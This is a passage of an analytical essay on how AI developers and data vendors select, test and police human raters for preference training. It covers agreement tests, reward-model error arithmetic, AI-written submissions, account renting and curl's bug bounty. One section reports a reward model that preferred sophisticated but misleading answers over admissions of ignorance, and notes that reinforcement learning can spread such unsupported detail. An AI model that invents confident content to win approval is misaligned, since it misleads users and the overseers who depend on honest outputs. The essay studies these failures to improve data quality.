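Anthropic took almost the opposite approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with a model would also judge its responses well. They therefore read samples of workers' writing, which was easier than checking the workers' labels.

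Bai and colleagues at Anthropic began with American workers on Mechanical Turk who held Amazon's "master" qualification. When they tried the general and international pools, spot checks suggested that the data were considerably worse, though they did not study this systematically. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers assessed these workers on the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and kept a list of those they wanted to continue with. They banned a few others for very poor work, and hired more people on Upwork after a similarly light check.

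In one set of tasks, the workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful response at each turn. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

Bai and colleagues measured agreement only afterwards, and did not remove anyone because of it. The workers and Anthropic's researchers chose the same response about 63% of the time, which the paper calls poor; random choice would have given 50%. The figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 72.6%, which is the rate of agreement among contractors on different material. It also doesn't show whether good writers make good judges, because nobody compared them with bad writers. Some of the disagreement may have come from people using their own ideas of helpfulness, as Anthropic had asked them to.

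Anthropic's workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, and at least this habit was plainly a mistake. Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Anyone could have found the broken links by clicking them, but reading a worker's messages to the model would not have shown whether that worker did.

### Meta and PLLuM: checking attention, checking agreement

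Meta used a multi-part test to choose annotators for the model described in *Llama 2* (2023). For a later project, Community Alignment, it wanted a public dataset that recorded how people's preferences differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made more than 233,000 comparisons in 2025. Their instructions were to rely only on their own opinions and to ignore what the company or anyone else might value.

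Meta tested raters' attention, because a test of agreement would have defeated the purpose. Everyone first completed ten training tasks, each a multi-turn conversation. In the training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests, in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, when the prompt requested a school science essay, one response was an essay and the others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Meta removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests.

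If each attention test counted as one task, people saw about one on average during training, and most had no chance to fail twice. Meta also checked people in groups of 500 who shared a country and language. A group could start the main work only after it passed at least 85% of its attention tests and reviewers rated at least 85% of a sample of its written explanations as medium or high quality.

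The 85% rule is fairly lenient towards individuals. Suppose one person in five chooses at random among the four responses, while everyone else always passes. The random choosers pass a quarter of the time, so the group's pass rate is 80% + 5% = 85%, which just meets the threshold. The rule is better at detecting a problem that affects a whole group, such as confusing software or a bad translation.

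During the main work, people had to explain 28% of their choices. Meta removed those who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or appeared to have used AI to write them. Over the whole project, it removed more than 350 people for failing several checks.

These checks leave room for unusual preferences, but they still affect who takes part. The explanations had to be in English so that the vendor could audit them, which kept out people who spoke only Hindi or Portuguese. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that some needed help by video call. Men made up 69% of the Indian participants. Meta ran a second round of recruitment to correct the imbalances, then selected a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matched its targets for age, gender and ethnicity, though it could not match education as closely.

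Recruiting people with different views helps only if the responses they rate also differ. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one, but if both responses are secular, their labels can't reveal the difference. Researchers usually produce the responses by running a model several times on the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models this way and found that in 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four responses contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasised economic and physical security. They got more variety by asking one model to write several responses representing diverse values.

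The PLLuM project, in which six research institutions built a family of Polish language models with government funding, returned to testing whether applicants' ratings agreed with reference ratings. Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues (2025) report in *PLLuM* that about 40% of the annotators came from the institutions and the rest through a contractor. For the test, the 70 outside applicants rated model responses, corrected faulty ones, wrote replacements and justified their low ratings. The project chose people whose ratings matched the reference ratings, who explained themselves clearly and who knew the subject matter.

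Every annotator then rated and ranked 100 items that experts had already labelled. The annotators got individual reports on their mistakes and discussed difficult cases as a group. Only those who agreed with the experts often enough went on to the real work, though Kocoń and colleagues don't give the cut-off. Senior reviewers continued to check samples afterwards. The process trained people as well as testing them, so a high final score could mean that someone had good judgement from the start or had learned what the experts wanted.

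PLLuM also sent every prompt on a controversial or harmful subject to specially trained annotators at one of the six institutions, the research institute NASK. This protected outside contributors from distressing material. The people judging the most contested questions, such as those about Polish history or politics, also all had the same employer and had taken the same course as a result.

### What developers no longer publish

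OpenAI's account of InstructGPT remains unusually detailed. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched five companies' public documents for how they had collected human feedback, including how they hired, selected and trained raters. He found nothing further on selection in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4 and later models, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Those documents don't show whether the company still uses a 75% cut-off, or any test of agreement.

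Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 say the company works with several platforms that hire and manage data workers. The documents list some of the work, such as choosing between responses, but don't explain how workers qualify for it. Google's documents for its Gemini models say it considers gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects, but don't specify whether these include preference labels.

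Part of the explanation may be that human raters do less of the rating than in 2022. Developers increasingly have a language model compare responses according to written principles, as Anthropic has done since the early versions of Claude. But Chalkidis also points to commercial secrecy, and the companies' own statements show that people still choose between responses. The detailed recent accounts come from Meta's public dataset and a publicly funded consortium. The reasons for openness in those cases don't apply to a company guarding its training methods, so the accounts are weak evidence of how commercial developers choose raters today.

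### What an agreement score measures

Two raters can agree 72.6% of the time for very different reasons. Suppose first that every comparison has a right answer and each rater finds it with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 72.6% then implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time. But the rate would be about the same if nobody made mistakes, everyone agreed on 45% of the comparisons, and opinion was evenly divided on the rest, because two raters picked at random would agree on all of the first kind and half of the second. A developer could improve the data in the first case by finding more careful people, but in the second could raise agreement only by excluding some of the opinions.

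The agreement rate alone can't show why raters disagree. Having many people judge the same item helps, and in the Community Alignment dataset at least ten people did so for 2,582 of the prompts. If nine out of ten choose the same response, the tenth may well have made a mistake. An even split suggests that the choice is a matter of taste or that nobody knew how to answer the question. It could also come from people whose own answers vary from day to day.

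Whether disagreement is a fault depends on the raters' role. Coyne argues that raters can have three roles (extending the developer's judgement, supplying evidence and exercising authority) and that each requires its own way of choosing people and checking their work. The evidence role has two rows in the table because facts and public preferences call for different raters.

| Purpose of the raters | Whom to choose | How to check them |
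|---|---|---|
| To extend the developer's judgement | People who judge as the developer would | Agreement with the developer's labels |
| To supply evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement among knowledgeable raters, or established answers |
| To supply evidence about public preferences | A representative group, or people who know the public's views | Attention and comprehension |
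| To exercise authority | A random, representative group | Attention and comprehension |

Coyne advises against using agreement or the developer's labels as a check in the last two cases. Attention and comprehension checks are a natural substitute, since they can catch people who aren't reading without penalising anyone for their opinion.

By this standard, OpenAI's test largely suited its purpose. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so it made sense to hire people who shared them. The question about recognising what offends particular groups suits that purpose less well, because there the contractor is a source of knowledge the researchers may lack. Coyne places Anthropic's workers in the evidence role, where their judgement deserved some independent weight. Selecting them on the quality of their conversations was reasonable only if that quality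 predicts good judgement, which is still a guess.

Community Alignment collected evidence about preferences. Its participants would have authority only if a developer committed to following their choices, including ones it disliked. Coyne argues that a developer can't give people this authority while selecting those who agree with it, because the authority comes from their independence. A company that screened out dissenters and then presented its model as reflecting the public's values would be shifting responsibility onto people who had never been free to decide.

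Even carefully selected raters can confuse their roles when instructions are vague. OpenAI told contractors to ensure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A contractor unsure whether a joke was harmful could reasonably have applied the company's view, their own, or what they thought most people would say. Coyne suggests that this confusion may explain some of the low agreement in published work. A careful person may answer "Which best fits company policy?" differently from "Would most people find this offensive?"

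### Minority views and wrong answers

Critics object that agreement tests screen out legitimate minority views. Suppose a screening test has 40 comparisons, of which 28 depend on facts and 12 on values, with a pass mark of 75%. A careful candidate whose values differ from the developer's gets 27 of the factual comparisons right but matches the developer on only two of the value comparisons. She scores 29 and fails. A careless candidate who shares the developer's values gets 21 of the factual comparisons right and matches on 10 of the others, so he scores 31 and passes. The test has rejected the better judge of facts and kept her values out of the reward model's training data.

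The survey behind Community Alignment suggests this is a practical problem. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries, showing them sets of responses that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, and the values expressed in the 21 models' English responses matched only 41% of those preferences. The survey can't show whether rater selection caused this, since training data and company policy also shape a model's responses. But a developer that hires only people who like its current responses is unlikely to learn what people who dislike them want.

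Some recent projects demand more agreement than OpenAI did, even on moral questions. *D2VBench* is a Chinese-language test of how models handle everyday dilemmas, such as that of a pesticide dealer whose products are poisoning a river but whose family depends on the income. Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *D2VBench*, required annotators to hold a master's degree, score at least 85 out of 100 in a theory exam and have "no obvious value biases". On 50 practice items, annotators also had to reach a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 with the reference answers. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

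kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For a two-way choice in which chance agreement is 50%, a kappa of 0.75 means agreeing 87.5% of the time. OpenAI's 75% agreement would be a kappa of only 0.5. Candidates could practise repeatedly until they met the standard.

This makes sense for part of the annotators' work, such as checking whether a dilemma was clear and its four possible actions were plausible. But they also chose the action that best fitted "universal values", which carries extra weight in a model's benchmark score. Someone who thought the pesticide dealer's first duty was to his family could have struggled to qualify. Agreement among the annotators who did qualify would then be poor evidence that the values are universal.

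The reply to the critics is that some tasks have wrong answers. A person who approves a dangerous dose of medicine, or picks a cruise advertisement when the prompt asked for an essay, isn't expressing a minority value. A developer that kept every unusual label out of respect for diversity would keep these too. This would also hurt people who hold minority views, because their considered choices would be mixed with random ones.

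Both sides can be right about different questions, so Coyne recommends dividing the work. Experts could check a response's medical claims, a sample of the public could judge whether it is offensive, and the developer could decide on its tone. In the screening example, separate scores would show that the careful candidate got 27 of 28 factual comparisons right and the careless one got 21. The developer could then hire the careful candidate for factual work regardless of her values, and use a different method to choose people for the value questions.

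Somebody still has to decide which questions are factual. Coyne's example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 American presidential election. There is a correct answer, but he would have a representative group decide whether the model gives it or declines to answer, because the question affects democratic legitimacy. Others might think a model should always state a well-established fact. Dividing the work also costs more, and the developer must then decide how much an offensive tone should count against an accurate answer.

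### What the reward model does with errors

Some bad labels will get through any selection procedure, and how much harm they do depends on whether the errors point in the same direction. Suppose that 70 out of 100 raters would prefer response A to response B if they judged carefully, and that 20% of the labels then flip at random. A loses 14 of its 70 votes but gains six of B's 30, which leaves it with 62. In general,

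observed share = q × (1 − e) + (1 − q) × e

where q is A's true share and e is the chance that a label flips. Subtracting one half from each side gives

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2e) × (q − ½)

If 20% of the labels are wrong, A's lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 12, or 60% of its true size. A stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. A rater who clicks at random still gives the label they would have given carefully about half the time, so a 20% error rate would result if 40% of the labels came from people who had read nothing.

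These errors still make the reward model underestimate how strongly raters prefer A. When they lower a 70% preference to 62%, the gap between the two responses' scores falls from 0.85 to 0.49 under the Bradley–Terry formula. The developer would also need about three times as many labels to establish with the same confidence that A is ahead.

Now suppose the same number of labels are wrong, but all the errors favour B, perhaps because B contains impressive links that nobody clicks. A loses 20 votes and gains none, so the result is 50 to 50 and the reward model learns no preference. If 25 labels are wrong this way, B wins by 55 to 45. Collecting a million more labels from people with the same habit would only make the reward model's wrong preference more certain.

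Random errors can also produce a bias if they affect some qualities more than others. Suppose a correct legal deadline should add 1 point to a response's score and a friendly tone 0.6, so that a correct but cold response beats a friendly but wrong one by 0.4. Every rater notices the tone, but the deadline is harder to check, and 30% of the labels that depend on it flip at random. The 73% preference for the correct deadline then appears as 59% in the labels, and the reward model learns to give it only 0.37 points. If the model simply adds the two qualities together, the friendly but wrong response now wins by 0.23.

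Anthropic's results may include an example of errors that consistently favor one kind of response. Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it chose the better response 86% of the time. In three cases it was wrong with high confidence, each time preferring a thorough, sophisticated-sounding response with misleading information to an admission of ignorance. Raters who reward polish without checking facts would train a model to make this error, though three cases can't establish the cause.

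The usual checks may miss such a problem. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model's scores predicted quite accurately how often workers would prefer one response to another. This tests whether the model has learned what its raters choose, so a model that had also learned their mistakes would still pass. Agreement between raters can hide the error too, so the developer needs some labels from people who have checked the links.

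Reinforcement learning can then make a small error much more common. If unsupported detail raises the score even slightly, training can push the language model to add it wherever possible.

A client who buys software has a better chance of stopping a fault before it does damage. On Topcoder, reviewers or the client can reject a submission that fails when they run it. If a defect does get through, it is in a particular piece of code that someone can find and replace.

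A developer can have a second person check each preference label before training, but both people may make the same mistake. Training mixes the effect of a bad label with those of thousands of others, first in the reward model and then in the language model. If the developer notices that the finished model invents links, it would have to find the labels that contributed to this, correct or discard them, and train again.

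Removing an unreliable rater's labels is much easier if each label has a code identifying the rater. Community Alignment includes these codes, but Anthropic's public dataset from the 2022 project does not. An outside researcher who suspected that one of that project's 20 or so most prolific workers had judged badly therefore could not find and remove that person's labels.

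## Scale AI and Mercor: careless and AI-written work after screening

A developer can choose its raters well and still get bad labels, because someone who did well on the entry test may later rush, click at random or paste in a chatbot's answer. Contributors to projects run by Scale AI and Mercor have done all three, although the two vendors had very different entry checks.

### Scale AI's project for Google

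Between March 2023 and April 2024, Scale AI ran a project called Bulba Experts to help train Bard, the Google chatbot that later became Gemini. Scale was supposed to staff it with authorities in their fields, and the work often required an advanced degree. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents and interviewed people who had worked on the project. Landymore summarises its findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

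The contributors came through Remotasks and Outlier, two platforms that Scale owns. A former Remotasks manager who reviewed and approved their work told Inc. that nobody ran background checks or verified degrees, even when the client required a degree. A former contributor, quoted in *AI Management* (2025), recalled "no authentication at the beginning".

Much of the submitted work was spam. The internal documents list gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes", meaning that people hired to write out their own reasoning had submitted a chatbot's. Many of these contributors still got paid because there were too few reviewers to catch them. The former manager said the team that assigned contributors once sent over 800 spammers, who then spammed every task.

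Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos, it called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. It also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that estimates whether ChatGPT wrote a text. Some of the people Scale removed came back by using a VPN, which disguises a computer's location. Contributors can evade a country ban the same way, and the ban also shuts out honest experts who live in those countries.

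Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed it had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Both accounts could be largely true, since Inc.'s sources were describing what contributors submitted and Scale what Google received. Neither Scale nor Inc.'s sources gave a figure for how much spam got through. Even if Scale caught all of it before delivery, it had already paid for some of it, which gave contributors a reason to submit more.

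A rough calculation shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose a task pays $30 and takes an hour to do properly, or ten minutes with a chatbot. Reviewers catch one AI-written submission in 20, refuse to pay for it and remove the contributor. On average, a cheat completes 19 paid tasks before being caught and earns $570 in three hours and 20 minutes. An honest contributor earns $100 in the same time.

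Removal is a serious penalty only for people who expect a lot more work from the account and can't easily get another. The Bulba spammers could come back with a VPN. A contributor whose projects tend to disappear within days, as happened to one person Dzieza interviewed, has little future income to lose.

### Contractors removed from OpenAI's projects

Mercor checked people more carefully. According to 凤凰网's version of Dzieza's investigation, the company's AI interviewed the same contributor, who then had to accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Mercor still had to remove people for using AI.

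*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes internal documents and interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, two of whom worked for Mercor. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three interviewed said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said it happened "all the time", and that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught. Cox gives no total, so it is unclear what share of contractors used AI or what share of those users lost their jobs.

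Some contractors review others' work, partly to catch AI use. They look for repetitive wording, chatbot-like punctuation such as too many dashes, and work finished suspiciously fast. Their instructions prohibit GPTZero and all other detection tools as unreliable. Reviewers also may not use AI, even to translate or correct grammar. They must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and must not tell a contractor why they suspect AI, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

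Early tests gave good evidence that AI-text detectors were unreliable. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) reports that GPTZero caught six of ten summaries written by ChatGPT. It also notes that OpenAI's own detector recognised only 26% of AI-written texts. Newer detectors may do better, but text from newer models may also be harder to detect.

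The signs reviewers look for are not very reliable either. In a 2025 survey experiment, Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) found that suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, and most of the suspected users came from one platform, so AI may not have slowed them down. Still, a reviewer who looked only for fast work would have missed many of them.

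Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. One contractor who admitted using AI said they had "just needed a little boost". They shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies. This person sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one, to sabotage the training. They doubted this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating responses.

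### Ability, effort and intent

A qualification test measures what someone can do when they take it. Most people try hard on a test they need to pass, so their results are little evidence of how hard they will try on their two-hundredth task, or whether they want the project to succeed. Verifying degrees would have kept many unqualified people out of Bulba Experts, but it would not have stopped a chemist with a real doctorate from pasting in ChatGPT's reasoning. Repeating the test later has the same problem if contributors know they are being tested. Some people also sell their accounts, so the person who passed the test may not be the one doing the work.

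Gold questions measure effort better, but they don't catch someone who uses a chatbot that knows the answers. Questions that current models get wrong are also getting harder to write.

Saboteurs are a different problem because sabotage takes skill. Someone who can't tell which response is worse can't reliably choose it, so the saboteurs who pass a strict entry test are the more effective ones. Where one response is clearly better, a random clicker picks the wrong one half the time and a skilled saboteur nearly every time. If 5% of the labels come from random clickers, the better response's lead over an even split shrinks by 5%, compared with 10% if they come from saboteurs.

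The fourth contractor was therefore probably right that one person among hundreds has little effect overall, but the effect could be much larger on a specialised subject that only a few people rate. A saboteur who always picks the worse response would fail almost every gold question and be easy to find, but one who does it in one task out of ten would still score about 90%.

### How many crowd workers use AI

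Veselovsky and colleagues made one of the first estimates of AI use by crowd workers in June 2023, when they paid workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a program to distinguish summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed from summaries ChatGPT wrote, then ran it on 46 new summaries. It classified 21 of them (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98% confidence. The sample was small. Summarising is also tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so workers were probably less tempted to use AI for most other tasks.

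A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research studies. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* reports that about a third of the 168 workers appeared to have used AI.

Xu and Malkin used a more ordinary task, a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, and recorded what participants copied and pasted. They suspected AI use if someone both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least as many times as there were open-ended questions, or admitted using AI. They could not confirm any of these suspicions.

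| Platform and date | Task | Workers | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | Summarising medical abstracts | 44 | 33% to 46% |
| Prolific, July 2023 | Summarising medical abstracts | 168 | 33% to 35% |
| Prolific, summer 2025 | Survey about drones | 50 | 8% |
| Mechanical Turk, summer 2025 | Survey about drones | 49 | 84% |

Everyone in the 2025 survey had an approval rate above 98%, so even a threshold stricter than the usual 95% did not keep AI users out. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants and none of the Prolific participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some of the Mechanical Turk participants were working together or were the same person.

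The newest estimate uses much better data. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) covers 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had donated their chat histories. The researchers matched these histories to 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, about 1,750 per person, so they could observe workers consulting ChatGPT instead of inferring it from writing style. AI-assisted submissions were rare and highly concentrated, but requesters routinely approved them.

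This is the best evidence that most workers on a well-run platform do their own work, although people who agree to share their chat histories may have less to hide. It is weaker evidence about data vendors, because a contributor who spends hours on a single rubric can save far more time with a chatbot than someone filling in a five-minute survey. The finding about approvals probably applies to vendors too, because a reviewer who can't recognise AI-written work has no reason to reject it.

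### What happens when requesters forbid it

Veselovsky and colleagues tried to discourage AI use in a second experiment, with 720 workers on Prolific. With no restrictions, the estimated rate of AI use was 27.6%. It fell to 24.0% when workers were asked directly not to use AI, and to 15.9% when they were also shown the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text. A vaguer request for a summary "in your own words" had little effect.

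On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting. They estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI, far fewer than in the unrestricted survey. But 29.4% now gave poor answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Some participants had apparently switched off the part of the web page that blocked pasting. Many of these workers were probably never going to answer carefully, and blocking one way of avoiding the work led them to find another.

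AI-written work can also look better than honest work. In the Prolific experiments, summaries classified as AI-written kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others, but they were also much more alike. A reviewer who reads one summary at a time would therefore tend to prefer the AI-written ones and could not notice that the collection had lost variety.

AI-written answers can also express different opinions from human ones. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle people's data, about 30% of the answers that seemed to be human mentioned deleting it, compared with 11% of the suspected AI answers. Responses like these would distort the results for a developer collecting preference labels to learn what the public wants. Developers also use models to label data, but they know which labels came from a model. A contributor who secretly lets a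 chatbot choose deprives the developer of the independent human check it is paying for.

### AI-written bug reports and the end of curl's bounty

Software projects that pay strangers to find security flaws have faced a similar problem. One is curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, which has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to *The pressure*, a post on daniel.haxx.se by curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg. In April 2019 curl began offering a bug bounty, a reward for each confirmed security flaw, through the platform HackerOne. It paid more than $100,000 for 87 flaws.

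In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described real flaws. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people submitted flaws that a language model had invented. Stenberg found that HackerOne's reputation system for reporters and its other settings could not keep the bad reports out. Banning people did not help much because they could open a new account the next day.

Stenberg ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for made-up reports. He considered charging people to submit a report, but thought this would create more work and deter some who had found real flaws. The bounty has not returned, and curl's current policy rules out any reward.

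False reports have almost disappeared since then, though probably not mainly because the payments ended. Stenberg (2026) dates the change to the spring in *ignore the slop* and says that all of the hundreds of reports in recent months involved AI. Those reports are typically accurate and often include a working demonstration of the flaw. The models have become much better at finding real problems.

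The maintainers are now struggling with the number of good reports, which reached about ten a day in October. Since 26 October, they have asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where more volunteers can help, as Stenberg announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). They have also limited each contributor to two unfinished code changes at a time, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The limit applies whether or not the contributor uses AI, so nobody has to work out who does. A data vendor could similarly cap how much work a newcomer submits before someone reviews it.

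Better models solved curl's problem with false reports because a maintainer can run the demonstration in a report and see whether the flaw is real. But they make things worse for an AI developer paying for human judgement, because AI-written rubrics and explanations become harder to recognise.

### Scale AI's checks in 2026

Scale has replaced much of the manual checking with software. Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (June 2026) describes a system called Archie, which uses AI agents to check each submission against the project's rules and sends difficult cases to human experts. Scale requires the system to match expert reviewers before using it on a project. Other software checks for gaps and repetition across a whole dataset.

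Archie also checks the contributors. One part estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a response, another looks for unusual patterns in how the person uses the platform, and a third filters out gibberish. A separate model matches contributors to projects based on their background and past work. A computer science graduate might begin with basic coding evaluations and move on to harder projects after doing well.

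These checks address the failures at Bulba Experts more directly than a country ban, and they continue after the entry test. Scale doesn't report how often the checks miss AI-written work or wrongly flag honest work. An AI judge will also approve a chatbot's errors if the judge tends to make the same ones, as the models in Kohli's experiment did.

Scale reports instead that the AI labs it works with accept 97% of its data on the first pass. This is useful evidence that the labs rarely send work back, and they have a strong commercial interest in not training on bad data. But Scale doesn't define acceptance or explain how thoroughly the labs check. Suppose a lab inspects 20 items from each batch and accepts the batch if no more than three are wrong. It would then accept 97% of batches even if 6% of items were wrong.

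The 97% figure also doesn't establish who wrote the data. A lab that judges a rubric by its quality may accept one from a chatbot, just as requesters on Prolific routinely approved AI-assisted work. The figure also covers only the data Scale delivers after its own filtering. Scale could reach 97% with honest contributors or by discarding a lot of spam, so the figure doesn't establish how well it chooses people.

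### Removing the wrong people

Stricter enforcement also means more mistakes. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale had left 85 internal documents open to anyone with the link. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) describes spreadsheets that listed contractors' private email addresses beside labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". Other files named contractors whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". Strangers could edit some of the files, so a contractor's record was not safe from tampering. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing.

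Scale had therefore recognised some of its mistakes, but Ticong's account doesn't show what share of Scale's bans were wrong or how many wrongful bans the company had missed.

How often a detector accuses the wrong person depends heavily on how common AI use is:

share of flagged people who used AI = u × s / (u × s + (1 − u) × f)

Here u is the share of people who used AI, s is the chance that the detector flags someone who used it, and f is the chance that it flags someone who didn't. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI users and 5% of everyone else. On Mechanical Turk in 2025, where 84% of participants seemed to be using AI, about 99% of the people it flagged would be AI users. On Prolific, where 8% seemed to be using AI, only 61% would be. If 1% of people used AI, 85% of those flagged would not have used it.

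If every submission is checked, even a 1% false alarm rate gives an honest contributor who submits 50 pieces of work about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. This is a good reason to look at the overall pattern, as OpenAI's reviewers must. But a pattern can also mislead, because someone with a formal writing style may repeatedly set off the same alarm.

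The EU's Platform Work Directive gives some contributors a way to challenge these decisions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. If an automated system supported the decision, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can request a review, and the platform must send a properly reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

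These rules cover self-employed people as well as employees. Vendors such as Scale appear to fall within the directive's definition of a platform, because they organise paid work for clients and use automated systems to monitor it. But the directive covers only work done in the EU, so it doesn't help a contractor in Kenya or the United States.

The duty to give reasons conflicts with the advice to OpenAI's reviewers to keep their suspicions secret. A vendor might avoid the duty if people alone made the decision, but it would be hard to argue that they had if software flagged the contributor first. The vendor could instead identify the submissions it objects to and ask the contributor to show earlier drafts or explain the work on a call. This would give an honest contributor a fair chance to respond without requiring the vendor to publish a complete list of the signs it looks for.

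## Outlier accounts for sale: one person behind many identities

When a vendor asks a contributor to explain her work on a call, it learns something about the person on the call but still has to assume that she did the work. That assumption has become doubtful on Scale AI's platform Outlier because people buy and sell accounts.

### What buyers and sellers told two reporters

For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers joined Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people buy, sell and rent accounts on AI training platforms. Members mentioned Outlier most often, but they also traded accounts on other platforms, including Prolific. One WhatsApp group had about 1,000 members.

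Outlier bases its pay on what is customary in each country, so an account registered in Canada or Italy earns far more than one registered in India. Someone in a low-wage country can buy a foreign account, or work on one as a "tasker" and split the earnings with its owner.

The prices were low. One man offered an Indian account for $25, though few people wanted one because the pay was so poor. Another, "Rehan", asked $70 for an account that he said paid $35 an hour, so two hours of work would have covered the price. The reporters paid him the $70 and then another $30 he demanded. When he asked for $50 more, they gave up without getting the account.

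To find out about account renting, the reporters posed as a Romanian account owner and offered taskers 40% of the earnings. A Kenyan tasker called this "not bad", but said the Canadian owner of his current account gave him 50%. On an account paying $35 an hour, a 40% share would give the tasker $14 and the owner $21, though the owner would do none of the work. The tasker would still earn more this way if Outlier paid less than $14 an hour in his own country.

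Some of the people who replied worked on a larger scale. "Mugo" said he managed a team of taskers in Kenya who could handle mathematics, physics and chemistry. He had no accounts left for them because Outlier had blocked 40, and he could not work out why. Another trader claimed to prepare ten new accounts for work every day.

It is hard to know how much of this to believe, because Rehan was a swindler and the others were all trying to make a deal with a stranger. Some taskers sent screenshots of earlier projects, which is better evidence, but the reporters never took over a working account and did not estimate how many of Outlier's accounts have changed hands. Mugo's story is more credible than most because saying he had 40 blocked accounts made him a less attractive business partner. If it is true, one man gained control of dozens of accounts, and Outlier found them. A student in Germany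 who worked for Outlier also told the reporters that the company had begun banning many more people and investigating the groups that traded accounts.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work, and whether the trade in accounts could give malicious people access to sensitive material. Outlier did not answer either question directly. A spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting any work, that Outlier monitors behavior on the platform for signs of fraud, and that it promptly investigates suspicious accounts. Verifying identity before work begins does little to prevent renting, since an account's owner may pass the check under her real identity and then let someone else use the account.

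### Renting for better pay and rigging the results

The taskers who answered the reporters' advertisement wanted better pay. One of them said that accounts got suspended for poor work and that good work kept his active. Such a tasker has much the same reason to be careful as any other contributor. If he works on only one account, the vendor still gets one person's opinion from it.

However, the vendor is wrong about whose opinion it is collecting. A developer that wants to know what Italians think may be learning what someone in Nairobi thinks. The degree on the profile and the test result may both belong to the account's owner rather than the person using it. A reputation score earned by one user is also weak evidence about the next, even if both are honest.

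People also share accounts for reasons unrelated to fraud rings. AlgorithmWatch describes families who take turns on a single account, and food couriers who lend theirs to friends without work papers. Outlier's bonuses may encourage sharing. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) cites Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for two years and heard from workers about bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who slept for eight of those hours would have to finish a task every 4.8 minutes, while two people sharing an account could work in shifts.

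Using several accounts to skew labels in a chosen direction is a different problem. AlgorithmWatch found nobody doing this, and the saboteur Cox interviewed seems to have acted alone.

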